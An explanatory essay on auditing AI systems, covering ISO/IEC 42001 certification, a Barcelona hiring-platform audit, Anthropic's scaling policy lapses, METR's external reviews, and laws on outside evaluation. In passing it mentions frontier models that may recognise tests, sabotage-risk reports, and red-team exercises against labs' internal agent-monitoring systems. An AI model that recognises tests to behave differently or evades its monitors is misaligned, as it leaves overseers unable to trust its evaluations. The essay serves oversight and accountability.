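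A company can also seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which it governs AI. The organisation must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and justify leaving out any of the controls the standard lists. An outside certification body first reviews the documents, then visits to check that staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

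The standard does not set a maximum error rate or choose a fairness criterion. Our lender could earn a certificate while its rates of wrongful refusal differed by 15 points, if it had a proper process for assessing and handling the gap. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received this certification. The certification is evidence that the company had such a management system, but it provides little evidence about how dangerous its models are.

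Unlike these auditors, regulators can compel a company to cooperate. European data protection authorities can demand records and enter a company's premises. But such powers help only if regulators use them well, as New York's weak enforcement of its hiring law showed.

### What an auditor needs to see

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which means being able to choose a system's inputs and observe its outputs. Our lender's auditor could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's postcode. Any systematic difference in the answers must come from the system. The lender does not have to reveal its code, and the auditor can repeat the test after each update.

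Cen and Alur accept that this kind of access has blind spots. It can't establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. For our lender, it would also miss what happens after the model makes a recommendation. Other forms of access fill different gaps:

- Logs of real decisions show how the model and the loan officers treated actual applicants, including how often an officer overruled the model.
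- A model's weights let the auditor examine its internal workings or retrain it to look for hidden abilities. This matters more for a frontier model that may recognise a test than for a simple credit model.
- Interviews with staff can reveal shortcuts that nobody wrote down, such as approving files in batches on Friday afternoons.
- Internal records, such as drafts and minutes, show when people made a decision and what objections they heard.

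An ISO certifier relies mainly on records and interviews and does not need the model's weights. A New York bias auditor can work from logs of past selections alone. To check whether a document's claims are true of the system in use, an auditor usually needs the system's outputs or logs, even when the records are good.

Giving auditors more access also increases the risk of theft, because an auditor who holds applicants' financial records or a developer's secrets becomes a target. METR, which reviews Anthropic's risk reports, disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models from it earlier in 2026, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

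### Auditing a whole hiring process

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) shows how much an auditor can learn by following people through an entire process. Galdón-Clavell examined Barcelona Activa, Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff use the commercial platform TalentClue to find candidates for employers. Her data covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

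The process has seven stages. The agency receives a vacancy and assigns it to an analyst, who turns the employer's wishes into search terms and runs the search. TalentClue returns matching profiles, the analyst draws up a shortlist, and the employer chooses.

The overall result looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. In impact-ratio terms, women's hiring rate was about 93% of men's. The shortlists for different kinds of job looked less fair:

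| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women therefore did worst in full-time and better-paid jobs. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found the system non-discriminatory. That is true of an audit that looked only at hiring, but a single audit of shortlisting might have caught the problem or missed it, depending on the year. In 2017 the agency shortlisted about 18% of candidates, with a gap of 6.5 percentage points between men and women. If half the candidates were women, the ratio between the two shortlisting rates was roughly 0.7. By 2022 the overall rate had fallen to about 9% and the gap to 1.3 points,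 for a ratio near 0.87.

Galdón-Clavell could not determine what caused the disparities. The agency kept no record of analysts' search terms or their reasons for rejecting people, and it did not know which profiles TalentClue had left out. The data contained nothing about candidates' qualifications or experience, and 24% of records did not include gender. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce but did not appear in the data. The agency may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

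TalentClue did not give the agency or the auditor its matching rules or any fairness tests it had run, which is a common problem. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* points out that New York's law makes employers responsible for the audit, but vendors can cite trade secrets and refuse to take part. Job sites may also hold the applicant data an auditor needs without having to share it. Even if every supplier cooperates, the combined system may discriminate although each component passes its own test. A lender that buys part of its credit model has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it can insist on a right to audit.

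### Anthropic's rules for checking itself

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy combines a yearly outside review of procedure with less regular reviews of substance. The procedural reviewer might check that a risk report came out on time and that 200 employees saw the full text.

The company has shown what such a review might find. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four lapses from the policy's first year:

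- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the tests of autonomy named in the policy without updating the policy, which on one reading it had to do.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy described.

Anthropic judged the risk from all of these lapses to be minimal. They were not equally serious, though a checklist would count them equally. A three-day delay hardly matters, but a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic responded partly by relaxing its rules, doubling the interval between tests to six months. It had a sensible reason, since rushed tests may be worse, but a company that writes its own rules can always return to compliance by relaxing them.

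Staff may notice problems that leave no trace in the records. Anthropic lets them report suspected breaches anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's chain of command. Staff must also be able to take a complaint about the officer to a board member. The board receives a summary every quarter. The company promises to protect people who report and not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns.

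A full external review of a risk report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated research, and if the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not judge the conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report has been redacted to that extent.

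Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an external review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the reviewers. The reviewers must know how tests of AI can mislead, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on AI companies for their success. They see the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. However, the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, according to the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

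Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met the research threshold, which should make a full review compulsory for its next heavily redacted report. The wording leaves some doubt, because the threshold applies to a particular model and Anthropic relied on its expectations of future models.

### What outside reviewers have found

METR has reviewed several Anthropic reports, though the policy did not require it to. It began in October 2025 with a pilot report on sabotage risk. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed with the company's assessment. In March 2026, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

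METR's next review was more critical. Anthropic's February 2026 report had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6's release. The review probably improved the document, since Anthropic was expected to correct the public version, but nothing suggests that it changed a decision about the model.

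The August report shows why access to the private version matters. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, but only a reader of both versions could see how much uncertainty it left out.

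Anthropic can also be wrong about its own safeguards. In the August report, it disclosed that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and it revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic had described its safeguards and approved the description on time would have missed the gap.

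Direct testing is better suited to such problems. METR's *Updates* report that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise tests whether the monitoring works, though it does not measure how much harm the monitoring prevents.

### Who controls the published review

Some outside reviewers have had more freedom to publish than others. In its September 2026 review of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text.

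*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented and kept all their conclusions.

On 15 October, Anthropic promised METR better terms, including access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff received workspace and company equipment, and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

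METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers therefore have a second opinion but can't check the reasoning behind it.

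Critics also question METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors with similar ties might have to withdraw. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

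The strongest objection is about authority, because Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. METR is more financially independent than most auditors. It is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. A commercial auditor usually earns fees from the company it audits and may lose the client after a harsh report. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, needs more scrutiny on this point because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell AI services to businesses.

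Lam and colleagues list ways to protect auditors who depend on client fees. A law could stop auditors from selling other services to the same client, make them liable for false assurances, or let the government choose the auditor. The last option would most directly address the fear of losing a client, but it would require enough competent auditors, which the field may not yet have.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

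OpenAI has also let outsiders examine some of its work. For GPT-5 in 2025, it answered an "assurance checklist" about conditions that could have made METR's tests misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence in its results, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). In October 2026, an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities, as they had been asked to do.

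OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for outside testing when the company thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Anthropic has less discretion than this once one of its reports meets the company's two conditions for external review. Until then, the difference is small, because both companies choose when to invite reviewers.

Google DeepMind's framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's compulsory review. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from several private firms. METR's list of publications since 2025 includes separate reviews of Anthropic's and OpenAI's work, but Google appears only alongside other companies.

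The best basis for comparison is a pilot in early 2026 that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies gave METR more non-public information and editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. METR tested internal models and could read their reasoning. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, which could decide what confidential evidence METR made public but had no editorial control. Using one process for several developers makes it harder for each to choose the questions that suit it. But all four volunteered, and a company with more to hide could have declined to take part.

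### What the law requires, and what Amodei proposed

The European Union's Code of Practice goes furthest, requiring developers that sign its safety chapter to have qualified independent evaluators test high-risk general-purpose models, in addition to the developers' own tests. Developers may skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand technical access, including to source code.

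California's SB 53 requires much less. A large developer must explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. With each new frontier model, it must disclose how much it involved outside evaluators, but it could comply by disclosing that it used none. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's amended RAISE Act follows SB 53 and also does not require outside evaluation.

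In September 2026 Amodei called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, and would let the government block risky training.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The concern is that established companies will shape rules that keep out competitors. Hosting evaluators would take up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of Anthropic's. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies, as SB 53 largely does.

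A law would answer part of Gyges's criticism, because a company could no longer withdraw an evaluator's access at will. But it would worsen the shortage of evaluators, since every large developer would need its own team at once. Evaluators who work beside a company's employees every day may also come to see its problems as the employees do. Rotating them between companies would help, though each company would then worry more about its secrets.

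Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. No agreed standard yet specifies how to test a model for sabotage or how much evidence is enough, so two competent teams could examine the same model and disagree without either having made a mistake.

### When readers mistake procedure for safety

Anthropic could pass its yearly procedural review with a poorly argued risk report, as long as the report came out on time with every required signature. The review's limited scope is clear from the policy, but a headline saying that Anthropic had "passed its safety audit" would omit it.

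Our lender's applicants could make a similar mistake. If it put its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on its website, many of them would reasonably assume that someone had checked whether the lender treats people like them fairly, and the lender would have little reason to correct them.

Lam and colleagues recommend publishing the criteria with the result, which would help specialists more than loan applicants. Applicants might be better served by a short statement at the top of the audit, such as "We checked that the lender followed its procedure. We did not test whether its decisions were fair." An auditor should also disclose what it could not see or could not publish. METR did this in its November assessment, with a table of the important evidence that Anthropic's redactions did and did not allow it to discuss.
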